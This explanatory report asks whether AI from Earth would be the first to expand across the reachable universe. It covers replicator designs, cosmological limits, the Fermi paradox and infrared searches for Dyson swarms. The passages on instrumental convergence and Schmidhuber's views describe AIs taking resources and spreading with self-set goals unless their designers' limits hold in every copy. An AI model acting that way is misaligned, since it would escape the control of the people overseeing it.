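# Would AI from Earth be the first to expand into our part of the universe, and what responsibility would that carry?

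## What does it mean to be first in our light cone?

Astronomers have found no confirmed sign of life beyond Earth, let alone of a civilisation that has spread from star to star. Some scientists and philosophers therefore argue that Earth may be the first place in our part of the universe to produce such a civilisation, and that its travellers would most likely be machines running artificial intelligence (AI). If they are right, choices people make about AI over the coming decades could help determine what happens in billions of galaxies, because nobody else is in a position to do so.

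The claim to be first involves physics, astronomy, statistics and ethics, and its defenders do not always mean the same thing by "first". In this report, an *expanding civilisation* is one, biological or artificial, that keeps spreading to new stars and galaxies. Its *expansion front* is the outer edge of the region it holds.

### Who makes the claim

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist whose group developed the "long short-term memory" network once used in much speech recognition and translation software, has predicted for years that AI will leave Earth. In *Falling Walls*, an essay for Scientific American (2017), he wrote that our biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and that space is hostile to humans but hospitable to suitable robots. He therefore expects AIs in search of matter and energy to build self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt, transform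 the solar system, fill the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years and carry on outwards. AIs can travel as radio signals to places that already have receivers, but getting the receivers there takes longer.

This argument holds even if most AIs do not want to travel, because a few kinds that do would be enough to start the spread. Schmidhuber imagines trillions of different AIs competing, and in *AI and the (Really) Big Picture*, a magazine article on Issuu (2023), he remarks that those that do not go where the resources are will have no impact.

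Schmidhuber's timetable has changed a little. The 2017 essay gives "billions of years" for the galaxies beyond our own. By 2023 he was speaking of tens of billions, with intelligence filling the visible universe when it is about 55 billion years old, some 41 billion years from now. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) again gave a couple of tens of billions of years, citing the slowness of light. In July 2026 he described how the process would begin on the Big Technology Podcast (transcribed in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber*, 2026). He said a robot just clever enough to operate existing machines could make more of its own kind, and that such machinery would work on Mercury as well as on Earth. He also acknowledged that robot bodies improve far more slowly than computers, which he regards as the main obstacle.

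None of this implies that we are first. Schmidhuber came to that idea by elimination, as he explained in *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2018). As a boy he suspected that the great voids between clusters of galaxies were bubbles a billion light years wide, where an AI civilisation was already using the energy of every star. Then he learned that gravity alone explains the voids. Next he wondered whether dark matter, the unseen mass that keeps galaxies from flying apart, might be civilisations so efficient that no light escapes them. But our own galaxy has plenty of dark matter too, and he saw no reason why such civilisations would have left any of its stars shining. After rejecting both ideas, he found it "quite plausible that maybe we are the first", at least within the few hundred million light years that we can observe reliably. That would make us much more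 important, he added, since a nuclear war here might then affect the development of the entire universe.

Schmidhuber returned to the subject in an interview that the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released in January 2025. The published description, in Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), lists a segment on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many old planets shows no trace of anyone else. The segment's topics include expanding AI bubbles and Earth as the first planet to "spawn an AI bubble". A longer version of the description on VoiceRank adds "the responsibility that comes with it". These are a programme's summaries of a conversation, and the 2018 remarks are a guess offered at the end of a long interview. Schmidhuber states the idea vividly, but the arguments for it have to come from other sources.

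Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, had published a bolder version in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that soon after a civilisation invents computing, by cosmic standards, it begins engineering on a scale that others could hardly miss. If many civilisations existed, some would have had a head start of millions of years, and we would see their work. Since we see none, he concluded that we are probably in the lead.

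The physicist Max Tegmark goes further. In *Max Tegmark*, another episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he guesses that nobody else in the observable universe has advanced far enough to build telescopes and computers. He reasons that the Milky Way alone has over a billion Earth-like planets, many of them billions of years older than ours, yet there is little evidence of any advanced visitor. Earth could be the first to expand even if his guess is wrong, because a thousand other civilisations could be building telescopes now without having sent out anything that keeps going.

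Robin Hanson, an economist who models how alien civilisations might spread, has a pair of words for this difference. *Loud* civilisations spread fast, last long and visibly change what they hold; *quiet* ones fail at least one of these tests. Why expect visible change at all? Hanson's answer, in *Robin Hanson*, also from the Lex Fridman Podcast, is that competition rarely rewards leaving things as they were. People turn forests into farmland and harbours into cities, and an expanding civilisation would presumably do something comparable to stars, so that we would see great spheres of altered sky. Silence from the sky counts against loud neighbours much more than against quiet ones. (His "grabby" civilisations are loud ones that also prevent others like us from arising where they rule.)

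### Light cones, and a galaxy we can see but never visit

Nothing travels faster than light, which limits both what we can know and what we can affect. On a diagram with time running up the page and space running across it, a flash of light spreads sideways as it climbs, tracing a cone.

Our *past light cone* contains all places and times from which light could have reached us by now. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a star's explosion there three million years ago is inside our past light cone. An explosion there two million years ago is outside it, and nobody on Earth can learn of it for another half a million years. Our *future light cone* contains all places and times that a signal leaving here now could ever reach.

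The *observable universe* is the part of the universe whose light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago. Its edge is now about 46 billion light years away, rather than 13.8 billion, because space has been stretching while the light traveled. There is more space beyond the edge, but we have no access to it.

The stretching also limits how far anyone can travel, and it is speeding up. Beyond a certain distance, new space appears ahead of a traveller faster than light can cross it. The *reachable universe* is the set of galaxies that a craft leaving now at almost the speed of light could ever reach. On current measurements, it ends roughly 16.5 billion light years away.

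The galaxy GN-z11 falls between the two limits. Telescopes show it as it was about 13.4 billion years ago, when the universe was young, and today it is some 32 billion light years from us. We can photograph it, but a craft that left Earth today at almost the speed of light would never get there. Likewise, anybody who sets out from GN-z11 today will never reach us.

Because the universe is expanding, most of the galaxies we can see are already beyond our reach, and more become unreachable as time passes. This undermines an argument in *Falling Walls*, where Schmidhuber reasons that the universe will last for many times its present age, so there will probably be enough time to reach all of it. That would be correct if the universe had a fixed size. His prediction that AI from Earth will fill the visible cosmos can therefore hold at most for the reachable part. That part is still enormous, but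 an expansion that starts later can reach fewer galaxies.

### Three senses of "first"

With these terms in place, "we are the first" splits into three different claims:

- **First to expand.** Nobody in our past light cone has ever become an expanding civilisation.
- **First here.** Nobody has yet expanded into our region, meaning the Milky Way and the galaxies around it.
- **First to arrive.** If we set out, we would get to most of the galaxies that we can reach before anybody else did.

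An imagined case shows why the differences matter. Suppose that a civilisation one billion light years away began to expand 1.2 billion years ago, at half the speed of light. (The stretching of space makes little difference at this distance, so we can ignore it.) Its front has covered 600 million light years and will take another 800 million years to cover the 400 million light years that separate it from us. Our region is empty, so we are first here. But light from the start of that expansion passed Earth 200 million years ago, so the event lies inside our past light cone, and we are not the first to expand.

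If they are loud, we could see them, but our view would be out of date. Our telescopes would show the near edge of their territory 800 million light years away, when it is now only 400 million light years away.

In the same case, whether we would arrive first depends mostly on speed. If we launched today at half the speed of light, the same speed as theirs, their head start would leave us first at only a fifth to a quarter of the galaxies that ships of that speed can reach, mostly those on the side facing away from them. If we launched at almost the speed of light while they kept to half of it, we would overtake them and be first at more than 99 percent of the reachable universe, provided they did not speed up or block us.

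The reverse can also happen. If a civilisation three billion light years away set out one billion years ago, no light from its departure can have reached us yet. Considering only this neighbour, we are the first to expand, in the sense defined above, and also the first here, but it may still reach many galaxies before we do.

An expansion that had already reached our region would have had to begin inside our past light cone, because it cannot outrun light. So if nobody in our past light cone has ever expanded, nobody has expanded into our region. Neither claim implies that an expansion from Earth would be the first to arrive elsewhere. That depends on events we cannot observe, some of them still in the future, so support for it has to come from reasoning about how common expanding civilisations are and when they tend to appear.

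The writers above shift between these senses. Schmidhuber speaks of "our local light cone" but means the nearest few hundred million light years, a tiny corner of our past light cone, so his evidence bears mainly on whether we are first here. Kurzweil's reasoning is about whether we are first to expand. When either of them goes on to say that the future of the cosmos depends on us, that is true only if we are first to arrive.

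### The argument in five premises

Nobody in this group sets the reasoning out formally. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. **Expansion is possible.** A civilisation from Earth, most likely an artificial one, could spread to other stars and then to other galaxies.
2. **Nobody has done it here.** Our region is free of expanding civilisations.
3. **Nobody else soon will.** If we stayed at home, most of the galaxies within our reach would remain empty for a very long time, or for good.
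4. **What fills the space matters.** Some ways of using those galaxies are much better than others, or much better than leaving them empty.
5. **We can influence it.** What people do now, or in the next few generations, has a lasting effect on whether an expansion from Earth happens and on what it is like.

If all five hold, people alive today carry some responsibility for most of the reachable universe.

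Physics and engineering bear on whether expansion is possible, and telescope observations bear on whether anybody has already come this way. The claim that nobody else will come soon is the hardest premise to check, and the size of the responsibility depends on it most. Suppose a nuclear war ended civilisation on Earth, as Schmidhuber fears. If no one else ever came, the galaxies we might have settled would stay empty. If others arrived after a billion years and took nine-tenths of them, the war's effects would be a delay, the loss of the remaining tenth, and whatever difference there is between their use of the space and ours.

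Whether that difference matters is an ethical question, and there are two separate reasons to doubt that it does. The machines that fill a galaxy might not have lives that can go well or badly, in which case filling it achieves little. Or the galaxy might end up with many beings with such lives whoever fills it, in which case it hardly matters that the first expansion came from Earth. Schmidhuber seems to value the spread of intelligence for its own sake, since in his 2017 essay he calls human civilisation a step on the universe's path "towards higher complexity". Someone who cares about happiness or justice will want to know more about what the AIs are like before agreeing.

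His views are also hard to reconcile with the premise about influence. He expects the AIs that spread through space to generate their own goals and to compete in ways that humans cannot follow, and in the 2017 essay he writes that humans "won't play a significant role" in the spreading. In July 2026 he similarly said that the new beings, rather than human-like ones, will shape the universe. If he is right, people can influence only whether the expansion happens at all, and their duty is the modest one he described in 2018, not to wreck civilisation first. Someone who believes that the designers of early AI systems can give them lasting values would draw a far more demanding duty from the same five premises, because people would then also determine what kind of expansion it is.

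## Could an AI from Earth spread across galaxies?

Schmidhuber predicts self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt but gives no design for them. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give one in *Eternity in six hours*. They asked what it would take to send a machine from our solar system to every reachable galaxy. They estimated that the version that used the most energy would need about six hours of the Sun's output, which gave the paper its title.

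They use exploratory engineering, meaning they look for machines that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually manage whatever nature already does and be able to automate any task that anyone can perform. They therefore treat self-replicating machines and AI as plausible within the next few millennia, since cells copy themselves and brains think.

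### From Mercury to another galaxy

This design sends out *replicators*, machines that build copies of themselves and many other things from the materials they find. In 1980, Robert Freitas used very cautious assumptions to design one that weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to copy itself. An acorn is a much smaller replicator. It weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 30 grams, including the AI and its manipulator arms, and keep 500 tonnes as an upper limit.

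A gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could hold about twenty times the paper's estimate of all the data in the human world, so data storage is not the obstacle. But the AI also has to run, so the 30 grams would have to include a computer good enough to find and mine its first asteroid.

The energy would come from the Sun. Robots on Mercury would mine the planet and turn half of it into thin mirrors and collectors, which would orbit the Sun as a *Dyson swarm*. One square kilometre of solar panels would power the first mining. The collectors made from that ore would beam down more power, which would speed up the mining. If it takes five years to turn ore into a working collector, and a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material off the surface, the robots would take Mercury apart in 31 years, most of it in the last four. Because the growth is exponential,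 other assumptions would change the date but have little effect on the outcome.

Electromagnetic guns, lasers or particle beams then accelerate the craft, so the craft need no fuel for departure. They fly straight to their target galaxies instead of hopping from star to star, since a longer coast adds only travel time and a higher risk of collision.

Braking is harder, because the craft has to bring the fuel for it. The speed that a rocket can lose is

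$$\Delta v = c \tanh\left(\frac{v_e}{c}\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, $v_e$ the effective speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ the mass before braking and $m_1$ the mass left at the end. The logarithm means that modest gains in speed multiply the mass. With nuclear fission, whose exhaust moves at about 4 percent of the speed of light, a craft needs 31 tonnes at launch to stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light. From 80 percent it needs 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore give each kind of rocket a speed that it can cope with:

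| Braking method | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass per craft | Craft per galaxy | Farthest reach (light years) | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 2 | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 2 | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 40 | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
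| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 40 | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

Launching 500-tonne replicators would take about 750 to 11,400 years of sunlight. The times assume the swarm converts a third of all sunlight and the launcher wastes half of what it receives. The version without a rocket works only for the most distant galaxies, where the expansion of space has slowed the craft by the time it arrives.

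The replicator lands on an asteroid or planet in its new galaxy, copies itself, builds another swarm and sends slower craft to that galaxy's stars. Starting from Mercury, it therefore takes two or three generations of machines to get to nearly every reachable star. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation lasting a million years could do this many times over with a small surplus of resources, and they do not expect anyone to devote a whole star to it.

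### Why the reach is limited

A craft flying at 99 percent of the speed of light can get no further than 13.3 billion light years, however long it flies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) explains this limit by starting from the *scale factor* $a(t)$, which describes how much space has stretched. It equals 1 today, and when it reaches 2, the distances between galaxies that gravity does not hold together will have doubled.

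Imagine a map of the galaxies drawn at today's scale. In a short time $dt$, light crosses a distance $c\,dt$. If space has stretched by a factor $a(t)$ in the meantime, that distance covers only $c\,dt/a(t)$ on the map. Adding up all the steps from now ($t_0$) into the endless future gives the greatest distance that anything leaving today can reach, in the form used by Davis and Lineweaver (2003), in *Expanding Confusion*:

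$$d_{\max} = c\int_{t_0}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{a(t)}$$

In a universe of fixed size, $a$ would stay at 1 and the sum would grow without limit. In ours, lengths will eventually double every 12 billion years, so each 12 billion years of travel will cover half as much of the map as the previous 12 billion, and the total is finite. If lengths doubled at that rate from today, the total would be 17.3 billion light years. Space is currently growing somewhat faster, which reduces Ord's total to the 16.5 billion light years given earlier.

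That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 percent of those in the observable universe. (The counts in the table are lower partly because they include only bright galaxies, at less than half of Ord's density.)

A craft that maintains a constant fraction of the speed of light can travel that fraction of the distance light could. At half the speed of light, it could travel 8.2 billion light years and reach an eighth of the galaxies light could reach. At a tenth, it could reach only a thousandth of them. The fission craft in the table reaches only 4 billion light years because it coasts, and the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. It could recover most of the lost distance by stopping occasionally and launching again. A craft traveling below about 0.2 percent of the speed of light might never leave the Milky Way.

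The reachable sphere shrinks by about one light year in radius every year, and roughly three galaxies, or one five-billionth of the total, drop out of it. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the galaxies, a hundred million years 2 percent, and a billion years 20 percent. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain reachable. A traveller leaving now at the speed of light could reach half of today's reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 percent within 100 billion. Whether the losses from delay are a reason to hurry is a moral question for later.

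All these figures assume that *dark energy*, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. According to a chapter of the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), the acceleration would then continue forever, but only observation can settle which kind of universe we live in. Ord considers the alternatives. If dark energy were weak enough for the acceleration to stop, there would be no limit on the number of reachable galaxies, although most matter might decay before anyone arrived. If it grew denser as space expanded, it would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. The measurements available to Ord in 2021 were consistent with a constant density but did not rule out the alternatives.

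### Why a machine is the likelier traveller

A ship full of people could do the replicator's job, since people reproduce and can build factories. But it would weigh thousands of tonnes, and its passengers would have to stay alive and cooperate for millions of years. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, lists life support, medicine, heavy shielding, a culture and a government among the things such a colony must carry. A machine needs none of these. Its owners can switch it off for the journey, store its AI as data, make thousands of copies and accept losing most of them. If software can run a human mind, people might still travel as data, and the gram of diamond described above could store the minds of everyone in Britain.

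Small machines also take little energy to send. Ivliev calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about as much as a large power station generates in half a day. It would cross the disc of the Milky Way in ten million years. He expects this kind of spread to be quiet and hard to see from afar.

Nobody can do this yet. Ivliev points out that no system beyond Earth can repair or replicate itself without supplies from Earth, and that no AI has run an off-world facility on its own for decades. He guesses that an industry with these abilities is 50 to 200 years away, and calls the estimate heuristic. He sees building blocks in the orbital data centres that SpaceX and others have announced, though these plans are commercial targets rather than tested engineering.

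### Would it go?

An AI that could leave might have no reason to. The usual argument that it would leave starts from how useful matter and energy are. An AI trying to prove theorems needs computers, one protecting people needs defences, and one making as much as possible of anything needs raw material. Very different final goals therefore lead to the same intermediate ones, which writers on AI safety call *instrumental convergence*. Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs will go where the resources are rests on the same idea.

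This argument is stronger for asteroids than for distant galaxies. By Ord's calculation, a craft that goes beyond 8.2 billion light years can never return or even get a signal home, so whatever it finds there is useless for a goal that concerns Earth. An AI might also gain as much by waiting as by expanding, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings and the universe is cooling. An AI that used a single galaxy and waited 500 billion years might compute about as much as one that used a billion galaxies but had to get their results home before the expansion of space cut them off. Ord notes that other researchers have questioned the value of waiting, and that hardware may not work at such low temperatures. Still, an AI with one enormous calculation to do might gain little from most of the reachable universe, while an AI that wants more of something everywhere,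 such as happy lives or copies of itself, would gain a great deal.

Other goals are bounded. An AI that keeps one city's water clean needs a finite amount of equipment, and its designers could also tell it to stay in the solar system. Defenders of the convergence argument can reply that even an AI with a bounded goal could keep adding spare pumps to make success more certain, with no obvious place to stop. That reply works only if the AI cares about tiny improvements in its odds and has no instruction to stop at "good enough". So the argument from resources shows that many AIs, though not necessarily all, would expand unless their designers succeed in limiting them and the limits persist in every copy.

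In a 2026 article that Ivliev discusses, Sergey Popov argues that rational AIs would suppress expansion because its main motives are prestige and romance. Ivliev answers that a few probes carrying archives would serve as insurance. He considers these backups worthwhile if $pV > c$, where $p$ is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that destroys a civilisation confined to one place, $V$ is the value it places on surviving, and $c$ is the cost of the backups. Because $c$ is tiny, even a small $p$ is enough. But this argument only supports placing copies around nearby stars, or at most in several galaxies, since reaching a ten-billionth galaxy would add almost no protection.

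A few willing travellers would be enough. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest they might be space enthusiasts, religious groups, people who want to spread happiness, or dissidents who want to escape. They add that a government determined to stop all these groups from expanding might itself expand first, by occupying the galaxies with "police probes".

Such groups would also need the means to launch probes. A Dyson swarm is hard to build in secret, and whoever controls it can refuse to launch anything. Ivliev's small probes need no swarm, so as they became cheaper, the swarm's controller would be less able to prevent launches.

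### Where the design could fail

The basic physics is sound. Sunlight carries enough energy, the rocket equation follows from relativity, and bacteria and acorns show that small things can copy themselves. The engineering is unproven, since nobody has built a factory that reproduces itself, taken a planet apart, made antimatter by the kilogram or launched a craft at even a tenth of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable.

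They assume that a craft can survive an impact as violent as a grenade blast and repair any lesser damage. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a speck of dust weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits that hard. The number of craft to send so that one arrives on average is

$$R = e^{dA\rho}$$

where $d$ is the distance, $A$ the cross-section of the craft and $\rho$ the number of dangerous specks per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies this comes to 31, which they round up to 40. Even with 40, there is about one chance in four of losing them all.

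Because the cross-section is in the exponent, the shape of the craft matters a great deal. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the craft can fold to a cross-section of one square centimetre while coasting. A 5-kilogram craft as dense as water would then be a needle 50 metres long. They give no other cross-section for the 15-tonne fusion craft, which would be 150 kilometres long at the same density. A more compact craft would need a shield, such as a thin screen flying ahead with a magnetic field behind it. They suggest this shield but don't include it in the design.

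They also warn that ten times as much dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group. But by their own formula, 40 craft per galaxy would then do as well out to 1.3 billion light years as they did out to 13 billion, which leaves about four million galaxies within reach. Space inside the Milky Way is much dustier, so the mass launch might have to start from staging posts outside it.

The braking figures are just as sensitive. The fission rocket extracts 90 percent of the energy theoretically available from its fuel. At 50 percent, its launch mass would rise from 31 tonnes to roughly 3,500 under the same equation. Magnetic sails, which brake against the magnetic field of the target galaxy, might avoid the problem, but Armstrong and Sandberg do not count on them.

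The machine must also still work when it arrives. A flight to Andromeda at half the speed of light takes five million years, and no engineer has tested a machine for even a thousandth of that time. Random breakdowns would be fairly easy to compensate for. If only one craft in a thousand still worked on arrival, the senders could launch a thousand times as many, which would take about eight months of sunlight instead of six hours. But extra copies wouldn't help if they all shared a fatal flaw, such as an essential material that always crumbled after three million years.

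Copying raises a similar problem. Ivliev argues that perfect self-replication is unnecessary because partial copying, repairs and spare parts are enough. This is reasonable between neighbouring stars, but a lone replicator in another galaxy has to make everything, including its own computer chips. It can check each copy of its software against a stored original, and with only two or three generations, errors have few chances to build up. But any fault in the first machine to arrive could spread to a whole galaxy. Some faults would end the expansion there, while others would let it continue with different goals. Ord remarks that in that case we might be tempted to say the original civilisation had not survived.

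Each of these problems looks solvable on its own, but Hanson gives a reason for caution in an undated blog post, *Beware Cosmic Errors*. Suppose you found a vast stretch of fertile, well-watered land that had been bare for millions of years. Either almost no seed ever fell there, or something hidden stops seeds from spreading. Similarly, a sky without expanding civilisations may mean that life like ours is extremely rare, that long-distance travel is much harder than it looks, or that we are further from it than we think. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that there is such a barrier, since it would have to stop every species, whatever technology it invented. But a limit on how long any machine can last would stop them all, because every species has to build with the same atoms.

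## Does the empty sky show that nobody expanded before us?

If machines can travel between stars and galaxies, somebody else could have sent them long before humans existed. The Milky Way is about 10 billion years old, and a craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cross its disc in about a million years. In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos where everybody was, and the puzzle is named after him. According to Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*, Fermi supposed that aliens could not travel between the stars or had never found Earth, not that they didn't exist. The astronomer Michael Hart turned Fermi's question into an argument that nobody is out there.

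### From "not here" to "do not exist"

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, starts from the observation, which he calls Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space live on Earth now. He argues that if other civilisations existed in our galaxy, some would have learned to cross space and settled the galaxy as humans settled the Earth, so they would be here. He then considers ways to avoid this conclusion.

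Interstellar travel might be too hard, but Hart calculates that a fusion-powered ship carrying about nine times its own weight in fuel could reach a tenth of the speed of light and stop again. Several generations of people could live aboard during the voyage, or robots could go instead.

Hart thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the sky were empty only because nobody had had time to cross the galaxy. If a species settled the hundred nearest stars and each colony then did the same, its frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if the settlers paused at every stop for as long as they had travelled. Hart rounds this up to two million years. The galaxy has existed for about five thousand times that long, so for lack of time to explain the empty sky, the first species able and willing to travel would have to have appeared within the last two million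 years, just before us.

Other civilizations might also have chosen not to come. Hart imagines that in 600,000 BC the inhabitants of Vega preferred contemplation to space travel. For this to explain their absence from Earth, they must have kept that preference in every millennium since, and so must everybody living around Sirius and Altair. An explanation based on motives works only if it holds for every species at every stage of its history. Hart makes the same objection to the idea that visitors came and left, since it fails if even one group stayed.

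In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler considered self-copying probes instead of Hart's settlers. Ornstein (1982) noted in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* that such machines are cheaper to support and less fragile than people. Their makers would pay for only a few probes, enough for one to succeed in another solar system. Tipler estimated that the probes would fill the galaxy within 300 million years (Centauri Dreams, 2026). That is much longer than Hart's settlers would need, but only 3 percent of the galaxy's age.

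The empty sky shows that nobody expanded before us only if travel is possible, at least one civilisation keeps at it for long enough, and we would notice the result. Carl Sagan and William Newman questioned the second assumption in 1983. Universe Today reports that they disputed how fast settlement would spread, whether anyone would want to expand without limit, and whether colonies would last for millions of years. They also thought that wise civilisations might avoid self-copying probes because these could overrun the galaxy. Ivliev describes a related model by Geoffrey Landis, in which colonies have a limited range and some choose not to go on, so settlement can leave large regions of the galaxy empty. These objections are strongest against settlers who hop from star to star. The craft that Armstrong and Sandberg designed fly straight to their targets, so they could skip over the gaps.

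Hart's argument is about the Milky Way, so at best it shows that we are first in this galaxy. In 2026 David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, extended it to the whole universe. Universe Today describes his model, in which a galaxy becomes "infected" either from within or by a neighbour, and nobody like us can arise there afterwards. If infections started more often than once per 100,000 galaxies and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, 99.9 percent of the universe would be infected by now. Kipping considers this incompatible with our experience and infers that fewer than one star system in 10 quadrillion has ever started an infection.

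A *selection effect* weakens that last step: our observations are biased because we can only make them from places where observers like us could arise. In the universe Kipping rules out, one galaxy in a thousand is still unsettled, and everybody like us lives in one of those, so they would all find their own galaxy empty, just as we do. The same effect weakens Fact A, because if somebody had settled Earth a hundred million years ago, humans would probably never have evolved. How much it weakens the argument depends on how we should reason about the number of observers a theory predicts, which philosophers dispute.

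Distant galaxies are better evidence, since we could exist whether or not somebody had rebuilt them.

### Searching for waste heat

A civilisation that runs on starlight has to release the energy after using it, mostly as heat. If machines captured much of a galaxy's light, the galaxy would look dim to our eyes but unusually bright in the mid-infrared, where objects between roughly −170 and 330 °C glow. Astronomers can therefore search for large energy users without guessing what the energy is for.

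Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, used data from WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. About 100,000 galaxies appear in its images as more than points of light, a thousand times as many as the only earlier search of this kind had covered. The team removed stars and artefacts from the catalogue, sorted some 76,000 images by eye and were left with 563 very red sources. They found no galaxy in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into waste heat, and 50 in which the figure could be above 50 percent.

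That does not make the 50 galaxies promising candidates, because dust warmed by young stars glows at the same wavelengths. One of the 50 is Arp 220, a well-known pair of merging galaxies. The percentages assume that none of the glow comes from dust, so they are upper limits on what a civilisation could be using. Waste heat amounting to a few percent of the starlight would stand out in an elliptical galaxy with little dust, but a civilisation in a dusty spiral could use far more without anybody noticing.

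The survey is evidence against civilisations that use most of the light in whole galaxies, at least nearby, but it is little evidence against those that use only the energy they need to travel. A civilisation that built a single Dyson swarm in each galaxy, to launch the next wave of craft, would use one star among billions. The sample is also small compared with the roughly 20 billion galaxies within our reach, although an expanding civilisation would occupy blocks of neighbouring galaxies, which would make it easier to detect than if its galaxies were scattered at random.

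*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searches for swarms around individual stars in our galaxy, so it bears on whether anybody has expanded here. It started from about five million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light years, and picked out seven small red stars with more infrared light than expected, as if something were absorbing 7 to 17 percent of their output and giving it off as heat.

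Other astronomers soon suspected that the extra light came from galaxies far behind the stars. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to three of the seven candidates, labelled A, B and G. In 2025 they used networks of radio telescopes to show that the source near G is the bright core of a distant galaxy, powered by a black hole.

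In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (July 2026), Ren, Garrett and colleagues checked the other six candidates and three newer ones against archived images. They found strong evidence of background galaxies for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. Only candidates D and I showed no obvious sign of one. But the James Webb Space Telescope had already observed D and E, and Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) reported in *Project Hephaistos* that each has a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond away in the sky. At 15 micrometres, star D supplies only about 2 percent of the light that WISE had attributed to it. The archived images had shown no obvious contaminant near D, so the lack of a visible one near candidate I is weak evidence that anything unusual surrounds it.

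The original team judged that background galaxies could explain only a few candidates. They estimated that about one star in 80,000 has a misleading galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, and applied that rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. Zackrisson and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2024 paper, now consider this reasoning risky. WISE may have detected some of those stars at longer wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives 60 cases, but this is an overestimate because it includes galaxies that other checks would have caught.

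Losing these candidates makes a heavily engineered Milky Way less likely, though it doesn't rule out swarms around some stars. If one star in a thousand had a swarm, the sample would have included about 5,000 swarms, and many of those that absorbed a tenth or more of their star's light should have stood out.

### Why a fast front is hard to see coming

Telescopes can warn us of an approaching civilisation only if its light gets here well before it does. Suppose that one starts to expand at a distance $d$ and that its front moves at speed $v$. If we ignore the stretching of space, the light takes $d/c$ to reach us and the front takes $d/v$, so the warning time is

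$$d\left(\frac{1}{v}-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

If an expansion began one billion light years away and its front moved at 90 percent of the speed of light, its light would reach us about 111 million years before the front did. Astronomers could see it coming only if they were looking during that period, which is short compared with the billions of years in which the front might have arrived.

The delay in what we see would also be more misleading than in the earlier example of a front at half the speed of light. Fifty million years after the first light arrived, the near edge would look 550 million light years away but would actually be only 55 million away. It would reach us 61 million years after that.

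How many expanding civilisations should we expect to catch on their way? Take all those that started some time $T$ ago. Light has reached us from the ones within a distance $cT$, and the fronts of those within $vT$ have arrived as well. If starts occur evenly throughout space, their numbers are proportional to the volumes of these two spheres, so the share that we could see but that has not yet reached us is

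$$1-\frac{(vT)^3}{(cT)^3}=1-\left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^3$$

The time cancels out, so the share is the same for our whole past light cone, no matter how the rate of starts has changed over cosmic history. The stretching of space doesn't change the share either, provided the front keeps a constant speed relative to the galaxies it passes.

The last column of this table gives the chance that we would see no expanding civilisations, assuming that an average of three started at random in our past light cone and that telescopes would detect every one still on its way to us.

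| Speed of front (share of light speed) | Warning from one billion light years | Share of starts still on their way | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 billion years | 99.9% | 5% |
| 50% | 1 billion years | 87.5% | 7% |
| 79% | 266 million years | 51% | 22% |
| 90% | 111 million years | 27% | 44% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 3% | 91% |

An empty sky would be surprising if slow expanders were at all common. If expanders travel near the speed of light, we should expect an empty sky whether or not they are common, because almost every civilisation whose light had reached us would have reached us too. The evidence against fast expanders is therefore mostly that nobody has arrived, and the selection effect is strongest for that evidence. At a tenth of the speed of light, the speed in Kipping's example, nearly all the expanders whose light had reached us would still be on their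 way, so a case against slow, loud expanders can rest on telescope observations instead.

Real telescopes do much worse than the table assumes. The Ĝ survey covered fairly near galaxies, but most of our past light cone is much further away. The survey could also miss a civilisation that used only part of the starlight.

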